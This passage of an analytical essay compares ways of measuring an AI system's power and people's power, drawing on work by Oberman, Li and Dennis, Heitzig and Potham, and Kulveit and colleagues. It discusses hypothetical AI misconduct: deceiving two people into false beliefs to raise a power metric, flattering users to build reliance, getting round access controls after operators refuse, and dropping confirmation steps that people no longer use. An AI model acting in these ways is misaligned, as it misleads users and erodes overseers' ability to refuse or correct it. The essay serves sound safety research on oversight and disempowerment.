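If each person correctly predicts what the other will do, one cooperates and the other defects. With ζ = 2, the defector has 0 bits of power and the cooperator has −3.17. Suppose instead that the AI leads both to believe that the other will defect. Each then cooperates, expecting a 1/3 chance of success from cooperating and 1/6 from defecting. Because both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4 and has −0.83 bits. The AI's overall objective gives extra weight to whoever has the least power, so the AI prefers this outcome, in which both people hold false beliefs.

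Their average chance of success has risen from 2/3 to 3/4 and the gap between them has disappeared, so one could argue that the AI has helped them. But the arrangement lasts only while they stay deceived. If either learned that the other was going to cooperate, they could raise their own chance to 1 by defecting. The AI would have to keep them from finding out, and under the measure, its success in doing so would count as an increase in their power.

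The paper acknowledges this risk in both versions and suggests penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what they are likely to do. That would deal with the example, but not with false beliefs about other things, such as the AI's own abilities. There is also no obvious line between this kind of influence and the kinds the paper aims for, since an AI that teaches people useful skills or settles their disputes also raises their predicted power by changing how they think and act.

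## Mixed views: different assumptions for different agents or moments

Mixed views let the assumptions about other agents vary. An analyst can be pessimistic about other agents when she measures a person's power but not when she measures an AI's, or she can expect everyone to behave normally except for one agent at one moment. Suppose a hospital pharmacist trusts the software that checks her prescriptions, and is right to on nearly every day. She might still want to know how much harm it could do on one bad day, or how well she could do her job if it gave bad advice from now on. She can't answer both questions if she makes the same assumption about every agent at every moment.

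### Why measure people and AI systems differently

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still secure, and an AI's power by how far it could move the world from the course the person would have set. Using one measure for both can mislead. Judging an AI by the results it is involved in would make a mediocre assistant to a gifted surgeon look powerful because of the surgeon's skill. Judging a person's loss of power by how much their behaviour had changed would miss advice that closes off options before it changes what they do, such as persuading someone to sell her car during a month when she wasn't going to drive.

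Caution is also a reason to make different assumptions for people and AI systems, but measuring an AI's power under best-case assumptions about other agents makes even a chess program look very powerful. Oberman's measure for an AI avoids this by assuming that the AI can affect only the part of a person's behaviour that follows its advice.

### An AI that can only give advice

Some safety proposals would confine an AI to answering questions, on the theory that a system that can't act can't do harm. The weak point is the person who reads the answers and acts on them. Oberman models this person as following the advice a fraction ε of the time:

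$$\Pr(\text{next situation is } y) = \varepsilon_t\,Q_{\text{advice}}(y) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\,Q_{\text{own}}(y)$$

Here $Q_{\text{own}}(y)$ is the probability of ending up in situation *y* if the person does what they would have done anyway, and $Q_{\text{advice}}(y)$ is the probability if they do what the AI's message directs. Both depend on the person's current situation, *x*, and the second also depends on $m_t$, the message in round *t*. The fraction ε, the person's reliance, changes with use:

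$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

The number η is high for messages that build dependence, such as flattering ones, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If reliance starts at 0, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0 in every round, it rises to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.271. The increases shrink because less independent behaviour remains. If δ is 0.05 instead, reliance levels off at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.05), or two thirds.

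The model leaves out a response that most of us would consider sensible, which is to guess the reason for the advice and then choose a third option. A driver whose assistant recommends a turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a different route altogether. In the model, she can only take the turn or drive the way she had planned. Her reliance on the advice also never depends on how good it is. Oberman chose this deliberately because he wants guarantees that hold for good and bad advice alike, but it means that the person never learns to distrust a bad adviser.

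### What the person can guarantee and how far the AI can reach

Oberman defines the person's power as a maximin value:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma}\; V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

The person picks a plan π for when they act for themselves, and the AI then picks the messages σ that do the most damage. The plan can respond to events but not to what the messages say. *V* is the total score the person collects under the utility function *u*, with later rounds counting for less. The person's power is the collection of these values, one for every *u*. Reliance is fixed at ε in this calculation. Taking the minimum over σ is a moral choice as well as a technical one, and Oberman connects it to Pettit's idea of non-domination.

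The AI's power is the largest deviation it could cause:

$$\text{Dev}(x,\varepsilon) = \sup_{\sigma}\;\text{TV}\left(f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon},\, f_x^{\text{own}}\right)$$

Each *f* measures how much of the future the person spends in each state taking each action, again with later time counting for less. The first *f* describes the future with the AI's messages, and the second describes the future without them. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two futures, so it ranges from 0 to 1. This distance measures influence, and Oberman notes that it is close to Dahl's definition of power.

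Suppose a driver follows her assistant's directions on 30% of days and takes the coast road on the rest. The assistant can put her on the inland road on 30% of days, so its power is 0.3. She can guarantee the coast road on 70% of days if she wants it. If she came to prefer the inland road, she could also guarantee that on only 70% of days, because the assistant might start recommending the coast on the days she follows it.

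The two definitions make different assumptions about the other party. The person's figure assumes that the AI does whatever is worst for the person. The AI's figure assumes that the person behaves as usual except when following advice. That prediction could be wrong, because a driver who noticed what the assistant was doing might delete it.

### Why reliance weakens one and strengthens the other

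Oberman proves that as reliance (ε) rises, what the person can guarantee stays the same or falls, whatever their utility function, and the set of futures the AI can bring about stays the same or grows. The proof shows that the AI can imitate what it would do at a lower level of reliance. Suppose reliance rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The AI can use two thirds of its influence as it did before, since two thirds of 0.3 is 0.2, and use the rest to tell the person to do what they were going to do anyway. It can therefore still bring about every future it could before, and perhaps more.

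This requires that, for anything the person could do, the AI has messages that would lead a compliant person to do the same thing with the same results. Oberman calls this assumption Echo. A pocket calculator doesn't satisfy Echo because it can't reproduce the mistakes its user would make in her head, so relying on it more could raise the accuracy she can guarantee. Without Echo, reliance can also weaken the AI. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI's goal is for the person to do A, but it can only send the message "do B", so it does worse the more obedient the person is. Echo seems reasonable for a chatbot, which can write almost anything.

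The proof also requires that the person's own plan ignores the messages. If the person can use advice as information, their guarantee is at least as high at every level of reliance. The guarantee doesn't change when reliance is 0 or 1, so the total decline is the same. Whether the guarantee falls steadily in between is an open question.

Oberman also gives an upper limit on the loss. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, a person with reliance ε can end up at most ε/(1 − γ)² below what they could have guaranteed alone, where γ is the weight on each round relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the most anyone could collect is 10, and someone with a reliance of only 5% could lose up to 5. The limit is so high because one piece of bad advice can spoil every later round.

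### When cultivating reliance pays

So far reliance has been a fixed number, but the AI's own messages change it. Oberman therefore asks when an adviser that wants approval would choose to build reliance. In his example, a person can do a hard task they value at 1 or an easy task they value at 0. Alone, they would always do the hard task. The adviser's ordinary answer and its flattering message both steer them towards the easy one.

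The adviser's reward in each round is the user's approval. A plain answer gets a reward of 1 + ε, because users who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly. A flattering message gets 0.1 less but converts 1% of the user's remaining independent behaviour into reliance. The example has no fading, and γ is 0.95.

In a fifteen-round session that starts with no reliance, a flattering first message raises approval by 0.01 in each of the fourteen rounds that follow. After discounting, this is worth

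$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097$$

which is less than the 0.1 it costs. Later messages have even less time to pay off, so the best adviser never flatters. A sixteenth round brings the gain to about 0.102, and flattery pays.

The change between fifteen and sixteen rounds is small, though. In a sixteen-round session the best adviser sends just one flattering message, for a net gain of 0.002. The same calculation for longer sessions shows how the effect grows:

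| Length of session | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 20 rounds | 4 | 4% |
| 50 rounds | 27 | 24% |
| No fixed end | 64 | 47% |

In this example, the person can guarantee a value of 1 − ε per round, which ranges from 1 to 0.53. The adviser's reward is the same in every row, and only the length of the relationship differs. An adviser with γ below 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91, would never flatter, however long the session.

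All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows what they would be for real users. The example also describes the best possible adviser, which a trained AI system may not resemble. It still shows that an adviser with no interest in power can build reliance because it wants approval, as long as reliant users give more approval and the relationship lasts.

### What limits on the adviser achieve

Oberman uses the model to test three safeguards. One is to check reliance at launch and then check that no message shifts behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Every message passes, even as reliance keeps rising, because a message can affect only the fraction of behaviour that follows it. A company would do better to keep measuring reliance and stop it at a fixed level, but that is the second safeguard, a cap.

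A cap on reliance limits the loss in what the person can still guarantee from their current position, but it doesn't undo earlier steering. Suppose reliance stays at a 5% cap while the adviser keeps pointing towards a situation that the person can't get out of. The person has a 95% chance of avoiding it in each round, so the chance of avoiding it for all 50 of the first 50 rounds is under 8%.

The third safeguard is to wipe the adviser's memory and return reliance to zero at regular intervals. In the example, a reset every fifteen rounds removes the reason to flatter. But it doesn't limit how much reliance a very charming adviser could build within one session, and a person may keep trusting the adviser after its memory is wiped.

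Oberman describes several weaknesses of his own definitions. They always compare against what the person would have done without the AI at the outset, but people get worse at skills they stop practising, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore those skills. The AI's figure also ignores how bad a change is. An assistant that could change someone's lunch order on 1% of days scores the same as one that could have them poisoned on 1% of days. He accepts this because total variation limits how much anyone could lose, whatever they value, but ignoring severity makes the figure a poor guide to which of two systems is more dangerous.

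### How this differs from a predictive measure of human power

Oberman considers Heitzig and Potham's work the closest to his own, differing mainly in purpose. They want an AI to maximise a measure of human power, whereas he studies how an AI with some other aim erodes it. He suggests that their measures could replace his guaranteed value, because his argument needs only a measure that never falls when a person becomes able to bring about more futures.

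Heitzig and Potham's measures don't seem to meet this condition. The measures allow for human error, so a person's power falls when a menu gets too long, even though every item on the shorter menu is still there. Heitzig and Potham consider this an advantage, because it discourages an AI from overwhelming people with options. But it means Oberman's result doesn't automatically apply to their measures.

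The two approaches also differ over a kind adviser who only ever tells a person to do what they already wanted to do. Suppose the person's reliance on the adviser has reached 47%. A predictive measure shows no loss, but Oberman's guaranteed value is only 0.53 because the adviser could change. The rule in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* falls between the two because people plan for the AI's worst permitted action, but their score depends on what the AI actually does.

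Oberman also gives a second figure for the person's loss, which credits the AI for its actual good behaviour. For the kind adviser, this credit exactly cancels the lost guarantee, so the figure is zero. It seems best to report both figures, since the first shows the person's dependence on the AI and the second shows that nobody has yet come to harm.

### One agent turns hostile for one step

A guarantee against an AI that is hostile forever can be very low, and it says little about what happens to people who expect the AI to behave and turn out to be wrong once. Li and Dennis measure this in groups of AI agents. Everyone follows their usual policy, except that one agent takes a single action chosen to do as much damage as possible to another, and then goes back to normal. The *one-step adversarial power* of agent *j* over agent *i* is

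$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s,\pi) = V_i^{\pi}(s) - \min_{a_j} V_i^{\pi}(s,a_j)$$

The first term is what *i* expects to collect from state *s* if everyone follows the policies π. The second is what *i* expects if *j* first takes the action $a_j$. It doesn't matter whether the bad action comes from a breakdown, an attack or a change in what *j* wants.

The measure compares *j*'s actions with one another, so harm that *j* can't avoid doesn't count. If every action open to *j* would leave *i* worse off by exactly 10, *j* has no power over *i*.

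We can apply this to the operator example with the roles swapped, so that a person can work alone or ask an AI for help. Suppose she expects help and asks for it with both goals. Her chances of success are 0.9 and 0.7, but an unexpected refusal would cut them to 0.1 and 0.2. The AI's power over her is 0.8 on the first goal and 0.5 on the second, or 0.65 on average. If it refuses, her average chance of success is 0.15.

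That is well below her worst-case power of 0.4, which assumes that she is ready for a refusal and works alone. Someone who wrongly trusts the AI does worse, so a worst-case guarantee can overstate how well people would fare if the AI betrayed them.

### How much reward to give up for safety

Li and Dennis train agents to maximise their reward for the task minus λ times the power that others have over them, where λ is a penalty weight. Their Attack-Defense game shows how this works. Two players each choose X, Y or Z, and one player's scores are as follows (the other's are the same with the roles reversed):

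| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plays Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plays Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X is the risky choice. It normally scores 3, but an attack with Z would reduce that to 0, so the other player's power is 3 and the penalised score is 3 − 3λ. Y, the safe choice, always scores 2, so the other player's power is 0 and the penalised score is 2. Y is better when 3 − 3λ is less than 2, or when λ is above 1/3.

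In a one-step game like this, λ works like a probability. If the other player attacks with probability λ, playing X earns 3 × (1 − λ) on average, which is also 3 − 3λ. A larger version of the game offers more degrees of safety:

| Action | Normal score | Score if attacked | Penalised score | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 3 − 5λ | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 2.5λ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
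| C | 2 | 0.75 | 2 − 1.25λ | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5λ | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | above 1 |

Li and Dennis prove that for any λ, every finite game has an equilibrium in which each agent makes the best trade-off between reward and exposure, given what the others do. Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium doesn't cover this directly, because the penalty depends on the agents' strategies as well as their actions. They therefore construct a second game in which, at random times, an adversary controls one agent for a single step. An equilibrium of this second game corresponds to an equilibrium of the original game with the penalty.

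If we read λ as a probability in a game with many steps, it corresponds to the chance of an attack at each step, not in the whole game, because the penalty applies at every step.

The penalty has to apply at every step for another reason. If agents cared about exposure only at the start of a game, they might sensibly work separately until one of them failed, then switch to an assembly line that any of them could ruin. They would trust each other more after a failure because their model allowed for only one. Li and Dennis avoid this by applying the penalty in every state, including states that can be reached only through a failure.

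### Experiments in a simulated kitchen

Li and Dennis tested the idea in 2023 with two small neural-network agents in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which players cook and deliver soup. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. A soup needs three of the same ingredient, and nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot. Each agent has its own distant pot, and they share a closer one. In 105 steps, they make eight soups if both use their own pots. They can make nine if one uses the shared pot, but the other can then spoil that soup by adding the wrong ingredient.

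In a second version, a wrong ingredient causes an explosion that costs 100,000 points. The researchers used a penalty weight of 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second. They compared agents trained only on the task with agents trained in two other ways. The sampling method occasionally makes a teammate take a hostile action during training. The penalty method works out at every step what the worst action would cost and subtracts λ times that amount. These are averages over five runs:

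| Version and training | Task reward | Power over each agent, added up over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, task only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary, sampling | 94.2 | 118 and 71 |
| Ordinary, penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosion, task only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosion, sampling | 105.0 | 297,351 and 78,370 |
| Explosion, penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The penalty method cut exposure in both versions but reduced the reward by about a tenth. The sampling method did well in the ordinary kitchen but failed in the version with explosions, because at a rate of one hostile action in 10,000 steps, the agents saw too few explosions to learn from them. The large figures vary a lot between runs, partly because either agent might use the shared pot.

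It is less clear that the ordinary kitchen needed the precaution. A total of 217 over 105 steps means that an agent would lose about 2 points from one hostile action at a random moment, while the agents lost about 10 points by guarding against it. The precaution makes sense there only because a weight of 0.25 at each step is like expecting some 26 hostile actions in a game. In the explosion version, the precaution is clearly worthwhile, because a weight of 0.0001 is like a 1% chance of one hostile action per game, and at that rate the expected damage is 14 to 24 points.

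These early results come from two agents in a tiny simulated world. The researchers could rewind the simulation to see what the worst action would have done, which nobody can do with a real team.

### Whether these figures can be compared or added

The driver who follows directions 30% of the time can guarantee 0.7, and her assistant's power is 0.3. These add up to 1, but the total can be higher or lower in other cases, so they aren't shares of a fixed amount of control. If she likes both roads equally, she can guarantee a satisfactory drive every day, and the total is 1.3. If the coast road gets her to work on time only half the time, and the inland road never does, she can guarantee being on time on 35% of days, and the total is 0.65.

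There is still a connection between the two figures. Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1, and we average over rounds. The person can always choose to carry on as usual, and the AI can change what then happens by no more than its deviation figure. So

$$\text{guaranteed value} \;\geq\; \text{value of carrying on as usual} \;-\; \text{the AI's deviation}$$

A low figure for the AI is therefore a good sign for the person, whatever they value, but a high figure isn't necessarily a bad one, because the AI may only be able to move the person between outcomes they like equally.

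To tell whether an AI or the people it helps have gained more power, an analyst would have to measure both in the same way. Heitzig and Potham, for example, describe an AI that does research and shares its findings with people. If only the AI can understand some of the findings, it may gain more power than the people do, even while it helps them. The analyst can use different measures if she only wants to know whether one party's power tends to fall as the other's rises, as in the grid experiments by Harris and simonsdsuo, because a correlation doesn't need common units.

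Adding up the power of different people raises a further problem, because somebody has to decide how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power, measured in bits, with the formula

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person *h* and ξ sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1 bit, but if one has 3 bits and the other has 1, it is only 0.68. If one of two people with 1 bit each lost it, no gain for the other could make up for the loss. With ξ = 3, no gain for seven others could. The authors admit that this may look extreme and defend it as a way of protecting a minimum of individual rights.

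Li and Dennis average across teammates when an agent has several, and leave open whether that is the best choice. Averaging seems a poor way to find concentrations of power. If one of ten teammates could lower an agent's score by 10 points and the others couldn't lower it at all, the average is 1, the same as if each of the ten could lower it by 1 point. Reporting the highest figure alongside the average would distinguish the two teams.

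### Whether one hostile step is enough

One hostile step is a reasonable model of a slip or a brief fault, but it can miss sabotage that takes longer. Suppose a machine has two safety switches and breaks only if both are off. If a teammate turns one off and then goes back to normal, the teammate turns it on again and no harm follows. The teammate's one-step power is therefore 0, although two hostile steps would break the machine.

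The measure also allows for only one hostile agent at a time. In Simpson's example, a slave has three masters, any two of whom could overpower him. If none of the three is attacking, each has a one-step power of 0 over him. To account for several copies of one AI system failing together, an analyst would have to allow for all of them turning hostile at once.

Time matters just as much for an adviser. When the person's reliance has reached 47% and the adviser has so far only echoed them, one hostile message loses the person 0.47 of one round's worth. If the adviser stays hostile and reliance stays the same, the loss is about 9.5 rounds' worth with γ at 0.95, twenty times as much. At the start, when reliance is 0, the one-step figure is 0 because a single flattering message does no harm if the adviser goes back to echoing. The danger in Oberman's model comes from many such messages in a row.

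Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work. An analyst could recalculate the loss for two, five and fifty hostile steps and report how quickly it rises. If the loss levels off early, people have time to notice and recover, but if it keeps rising, the result depends on how soon somebody would step in. Heitzig and Potham's optional safeguard goes further by having an AI plan as though it might, at some small rate, turn against people and stay that way. At a rate of 1% a day, the chance of such a change within a month is 26%.

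## Which growth in an AI's power each assumption detects or misses

A measure can give a sensible figure for an AI system's power today and still fail to rise when the system becomes more dangerous. To warn of a build-up of power, the measure has to respond to the ways power grows. The system might acquire better tools, people might trust it more, their refusals might no longer stop it, or their help might get it further than before.

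### Four ways for an AI to gain power

In the operator example, an AI that works alone achieves its two goals with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5. Requesting access changes these to 0.9 and 0.7 if the operator approves, and to 0.1 and 0.2 if the operator refuses. The operator approves half of all requests. Each row of the table below changes one of these facts and leaves the others alone:

| What changes | Worst-case power | Predicted power | Best-case power |
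|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The AI can achieve goal 1 alone with probability 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| The operator approves 80% of requests | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Refused requests succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.8 |
| Approved requests always succeed | 0.4 | 0.575 | 1.0 |

The AI might succeed more often after a refusal because it has found a way around the access controls. Asking is then better than working alone even if the operator always refuses, so worst-case power is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65. If the operator approves half the requests, the AI achieves goal 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8 and goal 2 with probability 0.65, for an average of 0.725.

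Worst-case power doesn't change when the operator becomes more trusting or when approved access becomes more useful, because it is calculated as if the operator refuses every request. These changes may well happen together. If the operator approves 80% of requests and approved requests always succeed, predicted power rises by 0.33 to 0.83, while worst-case power stays at 0.4. The rise is more than the sum of the 0.17 and 0.075 that the changes add separately, because greater trust adds more power when access is more useful.

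Best-case power rises only when approved access becomes more useful. Its most serious omission is that it doesn't detect when the operator's veto weakens. At the start, an operator who refused everything could hold the AI to 0.4. Once the AI succeeds more often despite refusals, refusing everything holds it only to 0.65. Best-case power stays at 0.8 because it assumes that the operator never refuses.

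Predicted power rises in every row, but it doesn't show whether anyone could still stop the AI. It is nearly the same when the AI has better means of its own (0.65) as when the operator trusts it more (0.67). The company could bring the more trusted AI back down to 0.4 by ordering the operator to return to strict refusals, but no order to the operator would bring the better-equipped AI below 0.65.

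Equilibrium power may also miss growing trust. It depends on what the analyst assumes about the operator's goals and beliefs, so it won't rise with the approval rate unless the analyst revises those assumptions.

An analyst can measure the remaining veto directly by borrowing from Li and Dennis, who calculate how much one agent would lose if another took a single hostile action. They chose this definition because they could train AI agents with it, and weren't looking for the most general definition of power. Here the AI is the exposed party. It acts as it normally would, and the operator unexpectedly refuses:

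| What changes | Predicted power | After an unexpected refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The AI has better means of its own | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| The operator trusts it more | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Refusals matter less | 0.725 | 0.65 | 0.075 |
| Approved access is more useful | 0.575 | 0.15 | 0.425 |

Greater trust makes the AI more powerful but also gives the operator more power over it, because the AI now relies on the operator's approval for both goals. This is reassuring only if the operator would notice a reason to refuse and would then refuse.

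### Why the same assumption can be cautious or reassuring

Assuming that other agents will resist gives a minimum estimate of power. This is cautious when measuring people's power, because they can count on having at least that much, but reassuring when measuring an AI's, because it shows only the least power the AI might have. The choice of assumption affects which changes in power an analyst notices, as well as how high the figures are.

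Swapping the roles in the operator example shows both sides of one relationship. A person can work alone or ask an AI for help, with the same chances of success as before. At first the AI helps with half of her requests. A year later it helps with 80%, but she has lost skills she no longer practises, so her chances of succeeding alone have fallen to 0.1 and 0.2.

| The person's power | At first | A year later |
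|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Predicted | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Best-case | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the AI keeps helping, the person is better off than she was, and the predicted figure reflects that. Only the worst-case figure shows that she has become dependent. In the earlier table, however, the worst-case figure for the AI's power did not change when the operator came to trust the AI. An analyst who assumed resistance for both parties would therefore see the person's position getting weaker but might see no growth in the AI's power. An analyst who assumed help for both might see no change.

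### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose the company restricts any system that scores above 0.6. If it uses best-case power, it restricts this AI from the start. If it uses worst-case power, it restricts the AI when the AI gains its own means or when refusals matter less, but never because of increased trust, even if that trust is complete. If it uses predicted power, it restricts the AI in three of the four cases but not when access becomes more useful, because the score is then only 0.575.

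Some of these alarms may be false even if every figure is correct. An operator might approve more requests because the AI has started making better ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, argues that deferring to an AI is not in itself a sign of disempowerment and is not necessarily a problem. The average of 0.67 doesn't show whether better requests justify the operator's trust.

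It helps to calculate power separately for goals that people would object to. Suppose goal 2 is harmful, and a careful operator approves all requests that serve goal 1 and refuses all that serve goal 2. The AI's power is then 0.9 on goal 1 and 0.5 on goal 2, so the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 without any increase on the harmful goal. If an operator instead approves 80% of requests regardless of their purpose, power on the harmful goal rises to 0.6. The company could find out which kind of operator it has by including some requests that should be refused.

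Missing a dangerous system is usually much worse than restricting a harmless one, which seems to favour the measure that raises the most alarms. But an alarm that always sounds gives no information. Suppose one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and missing it costs 99 times as much as a needless restriction. The company should then restrict a system if it is more than 1% likely to be dangerous. A best-case measure that flags every system leaves the probability at 0.1%, so its alarms don't justify a restriction. A measure that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of harmless ones raises the probability to about 1.8% for each system it flags, so the company should restrict those. It still misses one dangerous system in ten. (If a miss cost 20,000 times as much as a false alarm, the company should restrict even the systems that this measure cleared.)

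These figures are invented, and the real harms are hard to compare because a company can lift a mistaken restriction but may not be able to reverse a loss of control. False alarms can also make people less safe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that limits on AI often mean giving up something valuable, and that the more people give up, the greater their incentive to get around the limits. A company that has had to shelve many harmless systems may look for a measure that gives lower scores.

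### Thresholds, trends and training objectives

It makes sense to compare both bounds with a safety limit. If even the best-case figure is below the limit, the company can approve the system without studying its operator. If the worst-case figure is above the limit, the operator can't keep the system within it, so the company should restrict the system itself. If the limit lies between the two figures, someone has to investigate how people are likely to respond. With a limit of 0.6, the original AI and the AI with the trusting operator both fall into this middle group. The best-case figure here should count only help that the AI could realistically obtain.

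A threshold based on predicted power alone is risky because the AI may be able to change the behaviour being predicted. Oberman similarly criticises relying on human approval as a safeguard, because an AI that seeks approval has a reason to make people more willing to approve.

Predicted power is better for tracking a trend because it responds to all four changes in the example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority. It suggests that methods like those used in time-series forecasting might detect the decline earlier.

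To explain a rise in the AI's measured power, the analyst can hold one factor fixed at a time, as economists do to separate changes in prices from changes in quantities. If she keeps approvals at 50%, more useful access raises the AI's power from 0.5 to 0.575. If she keeps the usefulness of access fixed, more trust raises it to 0.67. She should also use the same goals and weights throughout, or the figure may change only because she has changed what she counts.

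An AI trained to increase people's power will look for whatever raises the measure of that power. Under a worst-case measure, an AI that made someone's breakfast every day would get no credit for it, because it might stop tomorrow, but it would get credit for teaching her to cook. Under a predicted measure it would get credit for both, and under a best-case measure it might get full credit for being able to make breakfast even if it never did. Training on a worst-case measure therefore favours lasting independence but undervalues ordinary help.

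Heitzig and Potham base their objective on predictions, and one of their examples shows that this can give an AI a reason to preserve human vetoes. A person wants the AI to do either A or B but gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. If the AI obeys at once, she gets what she wants with probability 0.9. The measure multiplies this by 0.99 for each step taken, so her score for each goal is 0.891. If the AI asks her to confirm first, and they start again whenever she doesn't, her score rises to 0.964. She answers this question wrongly 10% of the time too, but she still catches most of her mistakes. A second confirmation would lower the score to 0.958, so the AI asks only once.

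But this depends on her reading the question. If she confirms everything out of habit, asking catches no mistakes and only adds a delay, which reduces her score to 0.882. The AI would then do better by the same measure if it stopped asking. An objective based on predicted power can lead an AI to remove a veto because people have stopped using it.

Heitzig and Potham also describe a way to use their measure as a limit on an AI that is pursuing some other task. It may take an action only if

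$$\mathbb{E}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

where *P*(*s*) is people's combined power now, *L*(*s*′) is their long-term power in the state that follows, η sets how strongly the measure penalises periods of low power, and $\gamma_r$ sets how much the future counts. The right-hand side is the value of keeping people's combined power at its present level forever. This seems safer than telling an AI to increase the score as far as it can, since an AI that only has to avoid reducing people's power has less reason to exploit mistakes in the measure. It still relies on the same predictions, though, so it wouldn't necessarily protect an unused veto. The authors warn that limits of this general kind may be impossible to satisfy.

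### Vetoes that people no longer use

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. All three serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of the three can run without human work and thought. If AI can do most of the work, they depend less on people. In a milder version of the scenario, elections and oversight boards continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws mean.

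Suppose the operator in the example goes from approving half of the AI's requests to approving all of them, and only later loses the ability to make refusals count:

| Stage | Worst-case power | Predicted power | Best-case power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator approves half of requests | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The operator approves all requests | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The operator approves all requests, and refusals have lost much of their effect | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

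As the operator's approval becomes automatic, only predicted power rises. When the operator's veto then weakens, only worst-case power rises, because predicted power is already calculated on the assumption that the operator never refuses.

A worst-case figure may also count vetoes that people can't use in practice. Suppose the AI makes 20 requests a week, and each refusal leaves the staff with ten hours of extra work. An office with 200 spare hours a week can refuse every request, which holds the AI to 0.4. If layoffs reduce this to 100 hours, the office can refuse only half, and the AI gets 0.5. With no spare hours, the AI gets 0.8, even though the staff still have the authority to refuse. Limiting the worst case to refusals that people can manage would reveal the decline in the staff's ability to refuse. Competition may make refusing even harder, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms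 that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't.

Society can drift away from what people want while each AI system follows its own instructions. Measuring one system at a time won't be enough to detect this, however carefully an analyst chooses her assumptions. Thousands of systems might each have little power while people as a group lose theirs. It would be better to measure what people could secure together if AI systems stopped cooperating. Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure could be extended to the collective power of groups, but they don't develop the idea.

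The result also depends on which goals the measure includes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible economy in which people become richer but have less and less say over what it produces. If most of the goals concern private comfort, people's average power could rise throughout, so an analyst would need to report separately on goals such as changing a law or redirecting public spending. Similarly, someone living on government payments may have the same income as a wage earner, but if AI does the work, she has no labour to withhold when the government decides to cut the payments.

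Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Most of these describe how things currently run, so they fit best with the predictive view. They don't establish whether people could take over again. A government department might learn more about that by working without its AI systems for a week. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, and where the dangerous thresholds lie.

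How serious a loss of influence is depends largely on whether people could recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and notes that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence. It defines permanent disempowerment as a low score combined with the permanent loss of every realistic means of restoring influence. In the operator example, the company can reverse automatic approval by giving the operator new instructions, but new instructions can't make refusals effective again.

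The forecast behind any such measurement is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If the resulting disruption slowed AI development or led people to resist, a forecast that extended current trends would overstate how much influence people would lose. This objection applies less to the worst-case figure, because that figure concerns what people could do now.

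### Replacing the people who could refuse

Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that these people can question or refuse orders. A government also has to avoid doing too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from. AI systems that took over these jobs would weaken both restraints. This would increase the ruler's power, so an analyst who measured only what an AI could achieve for itself might miss the danger completely.

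Suppose a ruler needs at least three of five security units to carry out an illegal order. Each human unit has a 20% chance of obeying, and AI units always obey. The ruler replaces the human units one at a time. The ruler's chance of success under each assumption is as follows:

| AI units | Worst case: all human units refuse | Prediction: units decide separately | Prediction: units all decide the same way | Best case: all units obey |
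|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 1 |
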